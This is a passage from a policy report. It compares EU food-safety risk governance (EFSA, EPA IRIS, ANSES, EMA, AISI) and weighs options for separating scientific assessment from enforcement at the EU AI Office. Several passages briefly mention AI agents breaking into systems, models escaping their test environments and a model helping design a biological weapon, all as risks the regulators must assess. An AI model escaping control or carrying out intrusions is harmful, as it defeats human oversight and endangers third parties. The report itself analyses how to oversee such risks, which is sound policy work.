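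A real increase of 42 points in three years is hard to believe, and awareness is not among the topics that Eurobarometer's 2022 report compares with 2019. A change in the question probably explains much of the jump. In 2025 interviewers read out statements and asked whether people agreed, so nobody had to name EFSA. Someone who has never heard of it can easily agree that the EU has a separate scientific institution, because that sounds likely.

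In 2025, 79% of those who trusted EU institutions on food risks agreed that the separate institution exists, compared with 49% of those who did not trust them. The gap was about as large for the other three statements, so it is weak evidence that knowing about the separation builds trust.

| Statement | Agree, among people who trust EU institutions | Agree, among people who do not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
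| Regulations make sure that food is safe | 88% | 62% | 26 points |
| The EU relies on scientists for expert advice | 86% | 58% | 28 points |
| The EU has a separate scientific institution | 79% | 49% | 30 points |
| EU and national authorities work together | 82% | 50% | 32 points |

The largest gap was for a statement about authorities working together, which has nothing to do with separation. People who trust the EU probably tend to agree with any favourable statement about it.

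Individual countries do not show a consistent link either. In Estonia, the share of people who agreed that the separate institution exists rose by 18 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and trust in EU institutions rose by 12 points. In Bulgaria, agreement rose by 14 points, but trust went from 60% to 59%.

### Why a rise in trust proves little

These surveys began in 2005, two years after EFSA started work, so they have no figures from before the separation. There is also no comparison group, because every member state got EFSA at the same time.

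The survey method also changed in 2022, when the pandemic led some respondents in ten countries to fill in the questionnaire online. Two of those countries, Czechia and Malta, had the largest increases in trust in EU institutions since 2019, at 24 and 17 points. By 2025, when the survey no longer used online questionnaires, trust had fallen by 7 points in Czechia and 8 in Malta. People may answer more freely online than to an interviewer at the door, but opinion in the two countries may also have changed.

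A randomised experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could show several groups the same opinion on a food additive and vary only who signed it: a Commission department, a separate agency or a group of university scientists. They could also show half of each group a minority view or a dissenting statement from another agency. Any difference in trust would come from those changes and not from the pandemic or the news. Eurobarometer's respondents all answer the same general questions, so its surveys cannot isolate these effects.

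### Independence, openness or a lack of scandals?

People seem to care who employs a scientist. In 2022, 82% trusted scientists at universities or publicly funded organisations, while 63% trusted those at industrial or privately funded ones. In the Netherlands the figures were 90% and 46%, and in Germany 78% and 42%. This comparison is the closest to an experiment in the surveys, because it changes the employer but keeps the profession the same.

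But the comparison concerns independence from industry, whereas separating assessment from management makes scientists independent of officials. It is also unclear how people would classify EFSA. Its panels consist largely of scientists from universities and national institutes, and 84% of people trusted a similar group in 2025. But EFSA is also an EU body, and only 69% trusted EU institutions.

Openness is a second possible explanation. The EU's 2019 transparency law took effect in March 2021, between two of the surveys, and trust in EU institutions rose by 8 points from the first to the second. Trust in the food industry rose by 9 points over the same period, and the law might have contributed to that too, because it makes companies' studies public. It is less likely to explain why trust in farmers rose by 8 points between 2022 and 2025, when trust in EU institutions rose by only 3.

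Few people look at what authorities publish. In 2022, 17% of Europeans named institutional websites among their main sources on food risks, while 61% named television. If openness increases trust, it probably does so indirectly. A consumer organisation can read an EFSA opinion, check the data and tell the public whether it agrees, and 82% of Europeans trust consumer organisations on food risks.

The simplest explanation is that nothing has gone badly wrong for a while. In 2025, 41% of people said they paid no attention to food safety information because they assumed that food on sale was safe. People who trusted EU institutions were more likely to say this (45%) than those who did not (32%). Much of the trust may therefore come from people who rarely think about food safety.

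The earlier surveys also fit this explanation. Between 2005 and 2010, the share of people who were very worried about BSE fell by 5 points to 17%. The share who agreed that public authorities put consumers' health before producers' profits rose by 7 points to 46%, although 42% still disagreed. EFSA was in its first years then, but memories of BSE were also fading.

A lack of scandals partly overlaps with the other two explanations. If EFSA's work prevented a scandal, separation may have earned trust without anyone noticing. But stricter rules on feed and hygiene could have done the same. The surveys are equally compatible with separation having helped and with it having made no difference.

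### Did separation make scientists a target?

Separation could also reduce trust. When governments deadlock over a food product, the Commission usually follows EFSA, so the scientific opinion in effect settles the matter. Anyone who wants a different decision has a good reason to attack the science, even if their real objection is to industrial farming or the power of large companies. Politicians can avoid debating those objections by saying they followed the experts.

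Something similar happened with glyphosate. Some criticisms of the assessors were fair, but scientists who are asked only about cancer cannot answer people who object to weedkillers on principle.

The attacks did not visibly damage trust in scientists generally. That trust rose from 73% in 2010 to 82% in 2019, a period that included the worst disputes over EFSA's experts and glyphosate. Trust in EU institutions hardly changed. EFSA's own reputation may have suffered, but the surveys did not measure it.

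This problem also arises when one agency does both risk assessment and risk management, as the American agencies did whose critics prompted the Red Book. When the law makes a decision depend on science, people who dislike the decision will dispute the science, and separation mostly changes which body they criticize.

Decision-makers can reduce the problem by giving their other reasons openly, as the Commission did when it refused the health claim for glucose tablets.

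### Whom would people trust about AI?

Eurobarometer's food surveys do not cover AI, and people might rank their sources differently on that subject. Most Europeans have eaten all their lives without getting seriously ill, but they have no comparable daily experience of AI models being safe. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers just as OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by their agents. If trust depends mainly on a lack of scandals, the office has started badly for reasons beyond its control.

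If people judge AI experts as they judge food experts, they would believe university scientists more than the Commission or company scientists. University scientists make up most of the AI Office's scientific panel, so the Commission could benefit from letting the panel publish findings under its own name, even without a separate agency, but only if the public could see what the panel had concluded.

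### What the scientific panel has to publish

EFSA publishes its panels' opinions together with any minority opinions. The AI panel's rules also seem fairly open at first. Article 12 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay, along with the conclusions of any hearings.

The secretariat publishes an opinion unless this would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The article does not define strategic interests. It also does not require the secretariat to announce that it has withheld an opinion, so outsiders might never learn that the opinion exists. Commission staff run the secretariat, so they decide what to withhold.

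Article 12 does not mention minority views. Suppose 35 of the 60 members conclude that a provider's safeguards would not stop a model from escaping, and the other 25 think they would. A published opinion giving only the majority's conclusion would make the science look more settled than it is. The 25 could publicly explain their disagreement only if they revealed nothing confidential. The article does not mention qualified alerts either, and it is unclear whether an alert counts as an opinion or a recommendation.

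Providers under investigation have more access than the public, but only after the European Commission has sent its preliminary findings. Under the Commission's 2026 regulation on enforcement, a provider can then ask to see the case file. It receives every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the documents on the file without redactions, but they may not share them with the provider.

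This access does not extend to the panel's internal documents. Protecting drafts and emails is reasonable, because scientists argue less freely if they expect a company's lawyers to quote every early doubt in court. But the regulation's article on access does not specify when a panel document stops being internal. If the Commission treated a withheld opinion as internal, the provider could face a case shaped by scientific advice it had never read. The Commission may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, but this is of limited help to the provider, which would most like to see the passages that weaken the Commission's case.

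Food companies rarely have this problem, because they can read EFSA's opinion and any minority view at the same time as everybody else.

### How much secrecy does security require?

Some secrecy about AI models is necessary. If the panel describes a weakness that lets a model out of its test environment, publishing the details before the provider has fixed it could help criminals or careless users. A precise account of how a model helped to design a biological weapon would remain dangerous for much longer.

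Oddly, none of the three exceptions in Article 12 mentions these dangers. An account of a biological weapon is not necessarily a trade secret, so the Commission might have to rely on "strategic interests" to withhold it. This is probably the best justification for such a broad phrase, but it could also cover an opinion that an American model is dangerous, if publishing it would be inconvenient during trade talks. An exception for information that could help someone cause serious harm would protect the public with less risk of abuse.

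Assessors can usually publish a conclusion without the dangerous details, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with its hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview. If they have to leave something out, they can at least say so and explain whether it matters, as METR was able to do in its November review of Anthropic.

The AI panel could likewise publish its conclusion, the vote and a summary of any minority view, and state what kind of material it had left out. It could release the details of a software weakness once the provider had fixed it, and keep details of a biological weapon secret permanently. The panel could write these commitments into its rules of procedure, but would need the secretariat's agreement.

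## How have bodies with other arrangements fared?

The EU's own record has no comparison group, but other public bodies that divide risk assessment and risk management differently, or hardly at all, provide a rough one.

| Body | Who assesses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Until recently, a central programme for toxicity and the regulating offices for the rest | The EPA |
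| ANSES, for pesticides in France | One of its directorates | Its director-general, on a draft from another directorate |
| Germany, for pesticides | The risk assessment institute, BfR | The consumer protection office, BVL |
| European Medicines Agency (EMA) | Committees with experts from every member state, who also weigh the benefits | The Commission |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The institute | Mostly the companies, because AISI has no regulatory powers |

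### The US Environmental Protection Agency

The EPA both assesses and regulates chemicals, but from 1996 it kept part of the assessment separate from the regulatory work. Scientists in its research office worked out what harm a chemical does and at what dose, through a program called the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). The offices for air, water, waste and chemicals wrote the rules and mostly estimated people's exposure themselves. Jennifer Orme-Zavaleta, a former EPA science adviser, told Undark (2025) that this gave the IRIS scientists independence, because they were not evaluating a risk "for a specific purpose".

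In January 2025 more than 80 industry groups asked the EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, to stop regulators from relying on these assessments (Inside Climate News, *Dismantling of EPA's Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal*). In July the EPA announced that it would close its research office and create a smaller science office. With other cuts, this would reduce the agency's workforce from 16,155 to 12,448 (EPA, 2025). The new science office sits inside Zeldin's own office (Graham, 2026, *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*). The EPA moved most of the IRIS scientists to other jobs. They had finished an assessment of PFNA, a "forever chemical", in April 2025, and a year later the agency was still refusing to publish it, according to ProPublica.

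On 27 April 2026 the EPA's deputy head, Fotouhi, ended the central programme's role. *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026) tells the regulating offices to carry out all four steps of risk assessment themselves and to review earlier decisions that used IRIS figures. Finished IRIS assessments stay online with a disclaimer.

Fotouhi's main argument resembles the Red Book's. Assessors make policy choices, such as how wide a safety margin to use, and the right choice depends on the law the EPA is applying. He concludes that the office responsible for that law should make the choice. He adds that the offices had little say in IRIS assessments and lost time reconciling them with their own legal duties. The pesticides office already did its own complete assessments. These points are reasonable, and the Red Book's committee also opposed moving assessment into a separate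 organisation. But the committee wanted outside scientists to review a published assessment before the agency announced its plans. Fotouhi does not require such a review and lets each office decide how to make its toxicity findings available.

He also considers IRIS too cautious, citing its figure for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospital suppliers use to sterilise equipment. The figure concerns the extra risk from breathing in more of the gas, so it could be correct even though critics complain that it is at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body. According to Fotouhi, two debatable choices of method made the figure up to five times too low, which is a small error for a low-dose estimate. As a lawyer, he had represented Medline, which uses the gas. The EPA told ProPublica that he has complied with all ethics rules.

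The EPA's handling of formaldehyde, a gas that some glues and wood products give off, suggests what assessment by the regulating offices might look like. IRIS had estimated the cancer risk from each additional unit of exposure. In EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025), the chemicals office instead proposed a threshold, on the theory that levels too low to irritate the eyes and airways will not cause cancer either. With the threshold set at 0.3 parts per million, the office no longer expects some uses to pose an unreasonable risk to workers, according to AIHA's *EPA Proposes Threshold for Formaldehyde Risk* (2025). It still considers formaldehyde as a whole an unreasonable risk.

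*EPA’s proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025), a critique from PRHE at the University of California, San Francisco, finds that the proposal closely follows the position of the American Chemistry Council, an industry group. That finding is compatible with the EPA's point that two of its outside advisory committees had criticised the IRIS approach, and that one of them had advised against using the cancer figure.

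The EPA's notice also says that under the previous administration, from 2021 to January 2025, the chemicals office's leaders told staff to use the IRIS figures, and that the office kept using them after the committee's criticism. This account comes from the new leadership, which has an interest in presenting events this way. If it is accurate, managers decided which figures to use under both administrations, and the central programme had protected how scientists produced a figure but not how the agency used it.

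### France and Germany

In 2015 France gave ANSES, which already assessed pesticides, the power to authorise them as well. This combined two roles that EU food law separates. The EU still approves the active ingredients, and ANSES decides on the products that contain them.

There is a good case for combining the two tasks here. EU law already requires that a product work, not harm health and not pose an unacceptable risk to the environment, so a ministry that received ANSES's findings would have less left to weigh than in most political decisions. Letting ANSES decide also avoids handling each application twice and keeps the decision away from a minister who needs farmers' support. But anyone who dislikes a decision then has a reason to attack the agency that did the science.

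ANSES separates assessment from decision-making internally. One directorate assesses the product, another prepares the decision, and the director-general makes it (ANSES, *Produits phytopharmaceutiques, matières fertilisantes et supports de culture*, 2026). The agency publishes the decision together with the assessment's conclusions.

A dispute over copper products tested this arrangement in July 2025. Wine growers, especially organic ones, spray copper against mildew, but it is toxic to people and wildlife. ANSES ruled on 34 copper products and refused 17, because the companies' data did not show that the products met the legal requirements. Wine growers protested that they were losing treatments, although the 17 authorised products covered every previous use except hops. ANSES met growers, manufacturers and members of parliament to look for solutions, but it could not advise companies on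 how to improve applications that it was also assessing. A ministry that made the decisions but did not assess the applications could have given that advice more easily.

French politicians have tried or suggested several ways of constraining ANSES. A parliamentary question to the government, the Assemblée nationale's *Opérer le transfert de compétence d'autorisation de mise sur le marché*, raised the idea of moving market authorisation to the agriculture ministry, but ANSES still has that power. According to a campaigners' letter published by Médecins du Monde (2025), the original plan for the Duplomb law, a 2025 farm law, included a steering council for ANSES, but parliament dropped the council.

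The government then issued a decree in July 2025 that has the agriculture minister list pests and weeds that seriously threaten harvests and that farmers have too few means to fight. The head of ANSES must take the list, which can cover up to 15% of all registered uses, into account when scheduling applications. This affects the order of ANSES's work but not its conclusions, though prioritizing some applications delays others when staff is limited.

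Another law, on the "farm emergency", followed in July 2026. Environmental groups asked France's Constitutional Council to strike out its provisions on how ANSES assesses pesticide risks, along with the return of two insecticides that harm bees, according to Welfarm (2026). In August the council upheld most of the law, including the return of the insecticides for four crops. But it attached two reservations about ANSES, one on tacit authorisation, under which the agency's silence would count as approval, and one on the agency's powers to impose restrictions. Farm unions question both reservations in a statement from Jeunes Agriculteurs (2026).

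ANSES also faces the opposite complaint. In September 2025 a Paris appeal court found it at fault for not assessing pesticides against the latest science and ordered a review of existing authorisations, according to a parliamentary text from the Assemblée nationale. The government appealed. Between January 2023 and May 2026 the agency dealt with 268 court cases about pesticides and 42 about all its other work. Both companies and campaign groups bring these cases. An agency that only gave opinions would probably have faced fewer cases.

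Germany separated risk assessment from risk management in 2002. BfR assesses risks and BVL authorises pesticides, and both answer to the federal agriculture ministry. The split did not stop BfR copying from the companies' application for glyphosate, because that problem arose entirely within the assessment. BfR has disagreed publicly with EFSA over bisphenol A, so it does not simply follow other scientific bodies. But neither episode tested whether BfR would contradict its own minister, which is harder than contradicting EFSA.

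### The European Medicines Agency

The EMA's experts decide whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, which is most of the decision to authorise it. The Commission formally grants the authorisation but, according to Chatzopoulou and colleagues, "mostly rubberstamps" the experts' opinions.

They attribute this partly to the committees' membership. Every EU country appoints a member to the EMA's committee on human medicines, so national experts can settle their differences before the agency gives its opinion. EFSA has no such rule, and eight countries accounted for 72% of the 117 appointments to its panel on genetically modified organisms between 2003 and 2021. Croatia, Cyprus, Lithuania and Luxembourg, which tended to vote against these products, never had a member.

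The Amflora potato shows what can happen when governments join the process only at the end. In 2010 the Commission authorised farmers to grow this genetically modified crop, its first such approval in 12 years. An EU court annulled the authorisation in 2013 because the Commission had not properly involved the member states' committee. Chatzopoulou and colleagues think governments would accept EFSA's science more readily if their own experts helped produce it.

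This may be true, but a Lithuanian expert on the panel would not change the minds of Lithuanian voters who dislike genetically modified crops. Medicines are also an easier subject for a combined judgement, because the patient who risks the side effects is usually the one who might benefit. With an AI model that is good at hacking, the users benefit and other people's companies get hacked. Medical experts can reasonably judge whether a cancer drug is worth the nausea, but politicians should decide whether cheaper software is worth more cyberattacks on hospitals.

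### The UK and US AI institutes

AISI is part of the British government's science ministry and began in 2023 as a taskforce on the most advanced models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes it as a technical body with dozens of researchers, around £100 million until 2030 and no regulatory powers. It therefore can't order a company to hand over a model, and a company that dislikes its findings can refuse access to its next model.

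A body like AISI can still do a lot. It tested Claude Mythos Preview and a later version of the model, and published results on their hacking abilities that officials anywhere could use. But if the results had been alarming enough to justify stopping the release, AISI could only have asked Anthropic to stop it.

The American institute started at about the same time, inside the US standards agency, NIST. In 2024 it had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and it too had no regulatory powers. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Both institutes need companies' permission to do their testing, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Araujo and colleagues report a worry that the institutes' close relationship with industry could affect their impartiality.

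### Does a separate legal body protect science from a hostile government?

These bodies work in different countries, under different laws and on different products, and each had its own political opponents. Their experience can therefore suggest how an arrangement might fail, but not how often it would.

The clearest contrast is between IRIS and ANSES. Congress never established IRIS by law, so the EPA's leaders could reassign its scientists and end its role with a six-page memo. ANSES's powers come from legislation. Politicians who wanted to limit them had to pass laws or issue decrees, which gave opponents time to object and courts a chance to intervene. Parliament dropped the steering council, and the Constitutional Council attached reservations to the 2026 law.

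But the French government may have been less hostile than the American one, and legal separation was not the only difference. The EPA is separate from every ministry, but this did not protect IRIS, because the president chooses the people who run the agency. A legally separate assessor would be just as exposed to political pressure if the government could appoint its head and decide which of its findings to publish. A legal guarantee also could not prevent a government from cutting the assessor's budget.

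None of these cases shows a separate agency that only assesses, as EFSA does, facing a determined attack by its own government.

The AI Office's safety unit, like IRIS, exists because managers chose to organise the work that way, and they could reorganise it just as easily. Changing EFSA's role, by contrast, would require the Parliament and the Council to amend a regulation. The scientific panel is better protected than the safety unit because the AI Act provides for it.

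### Do assessors without powers get the evidence they need?

EFSA and the EMA cannot fine anyone, but they receive large amounts of data because companies need a favourable decision before they can sell a new medicine or pesticide. When the data on copper fell short, ANSES could refuse the product.

No company needs AISI's approval, so the institute depends on goodwill. That can work well with companies that want outside testing, but they may not be the ones that most need it. If nine careful developers let an institute test their models and a careless one refuses, the published results will look reassuring but omit the most dangerous model.

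Testing by consent has one advantage. A company may speak more openly to testers who cannot punish it, since a company that expects a fine will have its lawyers check every answer. In Mätzler's experience, the AI Office's dealings with providers were very cooperative until it began sending formal requests.

AI providers don't need approval before they release a model, so a separate EU assessor modelled on EFSA would start out like AISI, with no guaranteed access to models, unless the law provided it. The assessor would not need the power to impose fines itself. The Commission can already obtain a model's weights and source code for the experts it appoints, and could do the same for the assessor.

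## Which arrangements could the EU choose for the AI Office?

The EU could leave the AI Office as it is, divide the work inside it, strengthen the scientific panel, create a separate assessment agency, or give both assessment and enforcement to an independent authority. The staff and time figures in this table are rough estimates, scaled from other EU bodies where possible.

| Arrangement | Who tests models | Who decides | Legal change needed | Extra staff | Time to set up |
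|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | AI Office staff, contractors and appointed experts | The Commission | None | None | None |
| Signed findings inside the office | A separate unit of the AI Office | The Commission, after a written reply to the finding | An internal decision or an implementing act | 5 to 10 | Months |
| Stronger panel | The AI Office, plus experts and laboratories that the panel hires | The Commission | An implementing act, and an amended AI Act for a direct right to information | 20 to 40 | About a year, or longer if the Act must change |
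| Separate assessment agency | The agency | The Commission | A founding regulation and an amended AI Act | 100 to 150, many of them from the Commission | About 3 years from the first proposal |
| Independent authority | The authority | The authority's board | A founding regulation and an amended AI Act | About 140 for AI, many of them from the Commission | 3 to 4 years once the law exists |

### No change

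The EU could leave the AI Office's structure alone, but the office's job grew in July 2026, when the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The office already supervised general-purpose AI models and had powers over AI systems that a provider built on its own model. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, and the model is the part of it that generates the answers.

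According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the AI Office now also has sole responsibility where two companies in the same group develop the model and the system. The same applies to AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, and CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists law enforcement, border management and the courts among these exceptions.

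The new articles let the office inspect companies on site, make their commitments binding, and impose fines and periodic penalties. These powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. During the negotiations, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* compared the proposed inspection powers, which included access to a company's premises, documents, employees and data, to those in competition law. Inspectors who visit a company about its chatbot may also learn a lot about the underlying model.

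The Omnibus also lets the office run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under its supervision. The office could end up advising a company whose products it may later have to investigate. For the same reason, France's ANSES could not give that kind of advice to makers of copper products.

The office has few staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Under the preamble to the final text of the Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026), the Commission should give the office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the preamble is not binding, and it leaves the amount to the EU's budget negotiations.

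The best argument for no change is that the office opened its first cases only in August, and nobody yet knows whether its managers will put pressure on its testers. The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs an agency to fix any shortcomings in enforcement (Zenner and Koomen, 2026, *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*). However, the Commission would be reviewing itself, as it did when it evaluated food law in 2018, and this time it would lose powers if the verdict were unfavourable.

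### Signed findings inside the office

The AI Office could separate the two tasks without moving anybody to a new institution. Suppose again that officials suspect a model would help criminals break into company networks. The procedure could run as follows:

1. The enforcement officials put their question in writing and say which attackers they are worried about.
2. A separate assessment unit tests the model and writes a scientific finding, which the office's lead scientific adviser signs. The finding gives a range of estimates, explains the uncertainty and records any dissent. It does not recommend a measure.
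3. The enforcement officials can ask for clarification in writing, but they cannot edit the finding.
4. They write a reply that says whether they accept the finding, which other factors they weighed and what they propose to do.
5. Both documents go to whoever takes the decision for the Commission. The office publishes them when the case closes, without trade secrets or dangerous details.

If the finding put the probability of serious harm at 2% to 8%, officials might accept that range in their reply and still propose no restriction, because the model also helps companies find weaknesses in their own software. Outsiders could then see that the officials had accepted the scientific finding and based their decision on the model's benefits. At present, outsiders would learn only that the Commission had not acted.

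The Commission has done something similar in competition cases, though the review covers procedure rather than science. Its hearing officers, who do not belong to the competition department, check whether companies under investigation have had a fair chance to defend themselves. Their report goes to the commissioners with the draft decision, and the Commission publishes the report.

The Commission could quickly introduce signed findings through an internal decision, but it could drop them just as quickly, as the EPA's leaders did with the role of their central assessment programme. Writing the procedure into the Commission's 2026 regulation on enforcement would be safer, because member states vote on changes to that regulation and the Commission could not abandon the procedure quietly. A provider could also ask a court to annul a decision that the Commission had taken without a finding. This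 would give officials a strong reason to follow the procedure, but it would also give companies another ground for challenging decisions.

The procedure would require few extra staff and little extra time. If the office produced 20 findings a year, and each took 40 extra working days to draft, review and answer, that would be 800 days, or about four full-time posts. A few more people would have to support the scientific adviser and keep records. If the assessors write up their results while they test, the procedure might add a week or two to a case. In an emergency, the finding could follow the decision to avoid this delay.

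The weakness is that the assessors and the enforcement officials would still have the same boss. The procedure protects a finding from changes after the adviser has signed it, but a scientist who wants a promotion may soften the draft before then. Sending each finding to the scientific panel and the enforcement officials at the same time would help a little, because the panel could question a surprisingly mild one.

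### A stronger scientific panel

The scientific panel has independent members but depends on the AI Office for almost everything else. At the panel's November meeting, the office presented the priorities on which it needed scientific input, then invited members to suggest their own topics "for discussion with the AI Office", according to the European Commission.

The panel would be much stronger with its own budget, a right to get information from providers, and a secretariat that answered to its chair. It could use the budget to pay members for preparing alerts on their own initiative and to hire a laboratory to test a model. The Commission would still make every decision, but it would have to answer the panel's opinions in writing.

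These changes need different kinds of law. The rules of procedure are the easiest to change and could require the panel to publish minority views. The AI Board endorsed new rules for itself on 18 November and will follow them from its next meeting, expected in March (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But the scientific panel needs its secretariat's agreement to adopt rules, so it cannot use them to become independent of the secretariat.

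The Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel covers the secretariat, payment and the number of votes needed for an alert. The Commission can amend that regulation with the member states' approval, without going to Parliament.

Giving the panel a right to demand information directly would be harder, because Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to adoption under pressure from an approaching deadline, so another amendment would probably take longer. As a halfway measure, the Commission could bind itself in the 2025 regulation to forward the panel's requests within a week, or publish its reasons for refusing.

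The Commission's nine scientific committees of 1997 struggled with their workload even with about 40 officials supporting them. A single panel might manage with 20 to 40 officials, including some engineers. If all 60 members worked 30 paid days a year, they would add 1,800 days, or nine full-time posts.

A strong panel would be better at checking the AI Office's work than at replacing it. Nine posts spread over 60 people is an awkward way to run a testing programme, because the members have other jobs and cannot leave them at short notice when an AI agent escapes. The office would therefore have to keep its own testers, and it and the panel might publish different results for the same model, as EFSA and Germany's risk assessment institute did for bisphenol A.

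### A separate assessment agency

An agency like EFSA would test the models and publish its opinions, and the current panel's experts could form its scientific committee. The Commission would ask most of the questions and make all the decisions, but the agency could start work on its own initiative. The founding law would have to guarantee the agency access to models and let the Commission fine providers that refuse.

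There is no close precedent for the size of an agency that only assessed models. Zenner and Koomen assume ten staff per supervised company for an agency that would also enforce the rules, which gives 140 for AI models and data processing. An agency without enforcement duties would need fewer lawyers and investigators but more test engineers, and it would need its own personnel and computer departments. A staff of 100 to 150 therefore seems plausible, compared with the 63 people EFSA had in 2003.

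EFSA started work three years after the Commission proposed it. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of the tasks AI models can complete would double ten times in three years. That trend may not last, but the EU would still need another arrangement while it set up a new agency.

The Commission could set up an AI agency faster by moving existing teams into it. Bruegel points out that the EU set up ECHA this way, by sending experts from the Joint Research Centre to Finland. An AI agency could begin with the AI Office's safety unit and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which is part of the Joint Research Centre.

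But the AI Office would lose the people best able to read an opinion critically. The Commission needs people who can notice when a test was too easy or an estimate depends on a doubtful assumption. Without them, it would either accept every opinion or reject the inconvenient ones for bad reasons. It would probably have to keep or hire a dozen technical staff for this, and both bodies would be competing for such people with companies that pay far more.

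### An independent authority that assesses and enforces

In its negotiating position of June 2023, the European Parliament proposed an independent AI Office, an EU body with its own legal personality outside the Commission. That office would mainly have advised and coordinated national authorities, which would have done most of the enforcement. The final Act gave the AI Office much more power over general-purpose models but did not make it independent of the Commission.

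Zenner and Koomen have proposed a Digital Enforcement Agency with both. It would enforce the AI Act, the EU's two main laws on online platforms and parts of its data law. Teams of agency staff and national officials would supervise each company, and a board would decide on infringements and fines. The board's chair and other full-time members would serve five-year terms. The Commission would still decide which models carry systemic risk.

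This would not separate risk assessment from risk management, because the same team could test a model and recommend the fine. The agency could add signed findings to its own procedure, but the proposal does not mention anything like them.

The agency would have 450 to 500 staff across all these laws. Zenner and Koomen expect about 350 to come from the Commission's enforcement units, so only 20% to 30% would be new. But the 350 are planned posts, not current employees, so the EU would have to recruit more people than those percentages suggest.

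Zenner and Koomen also want to avoid the usual resistance to new EU bodies. Bertuzzi, in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, notes that Brussels and national governments have been reluctant to give up powers, and that the governments do not want to pay for a costly new body. Zenner and Koomen would therefore convert an existing one, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU spending programmes, as part of the EU's 2028–2034 budget. This would save money on offices and administration. It would do less to reduce the political work, because an executive agency cannot enforce rules against companies, so the EU would still have to pass a founding law and amend the AI Act.

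Funding is another problem. An authority is harder to underfund if the companies it supervises pay for it, but the AI Act does not charge providers a fee. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, charges companies up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. Copying that formula would be a mistake, because a provider that made a loss would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, instead bases its fees on a bank's size and risk.

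Bruegel supports an independent enforcer for the Digital Services Act but thinks one may not suit the AI Act for now, mainly because the rules on AI keep changing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no provisions on general-purpose models, and legislators added them in a hurry after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Commission then proposed amending the Act in November 2025, before all of it applied. Officials who handle cases know which rules work badly, and Bruegel fears that the Commission would lose this knowledge while still rewriting the rules if a separate body enforced the Act. Bruegel also thinks that political pressure is strongest on the Digital Services Act, because that law affects freedom of speech.

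Zenner and Koomen reply that by the next budget period the relevant parts of the AI Act will have been in force for two years. That is not long, but if the technology keeps changing every few months, the rules may never settle and Bruegel's condition may never be met. Bruegel's argument is more convincing as a reason to keep some experienced staff in the Commission than as a reason to wait. Bruegel's comparison of political pressure dates from March 2026, before the Commission had begun to enforce the AI Act against American companies.

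### How much power can the EU give an agency?

The EU's treaties limit what an agency can decide. The Court of Justice set out this limit in 1958, when Meroni, an Italian steel company, successfully challenged a levy it had been charged. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers the levy to subsidise imported scrap metal. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion, because whoever has such discretion is in effect making policy.

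The Court relaxed this rule in 2014. The United Kingdom had challenged the power of ESMA, the EU's financial markets agency, to ban short selling (betting that a share's price will fall) in an emergency. The Court upheld the power because the law set specific conditions for using it and judges could check whether ESMA had met them. In 2024 the EU created AMLA, which can fine banks. Bruegel sees this as further evidence that agencies can have real enforcement powers, and so do Zenner and Koomen.

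The limit still exists, though. In June 2024, in a case about the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular, the Court held that an EU agency's plan for dealing with the bank had binding legal effect only because the Commission had endorsed it.

These cases would pose little obstacle to a separate assessment agency. Its opinions would not bind providers, so the Commission would not be delegating any decision. The Commission might follow nearly every opinion, as it does with EFSA, but it would remain legally responsible for its decisions.

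For an independent authority, the answer depends on the power.

| Power | How much discretion it involves |
|---|---|
| Requesting documents and testing a model | Little |
| Fining a provider that ignores a request | Little, if the law sets clear criteria for the amount |
| Deciding which models carry systemic risk | Considerable, where the computing threshold does not settle it |
| Judging whether a provider's safeguards are good enough | Considerable |
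| Taking a model off the market because its risk is too high | A great deal |

Bruegel sees less legal risk in delegating the AI Act than in delegating the EU's competition rules for large platforms. It regards the Act as a product law, under which the enforcer mainly checks that companies comply with set standards. That description fits the duty to keep documents on how a model was trained, but it fits the rules on systemic risk poorly, because no law defines how much risk is acceptable. Bruegel acknowledges that judging whether companies have done enough about systemic risks is complex and may involve some subjectivity.

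Legislators could reduce the problem by writing a threshold into the Act, if they could agree on one and keep it up to date. Or they could let the authority investigate and impose fines but leave the Commission to decide whether to withdraw a model. The second option is easier to defend in court. It would also restore part of the split in food law, because for withdrawal, the most political decision, the authority would assess the risk and the Commission would manage it.

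### Who wants to split assessment from management?

Few current proposals would separate risk assessment from risk management for AI models. Zenner and Koomen compare six plans for reforming how the EU enforces its digital laws, and none of them would do so. Their comparison covers digital law in general, so it may leave out a narrower proposal about AI.

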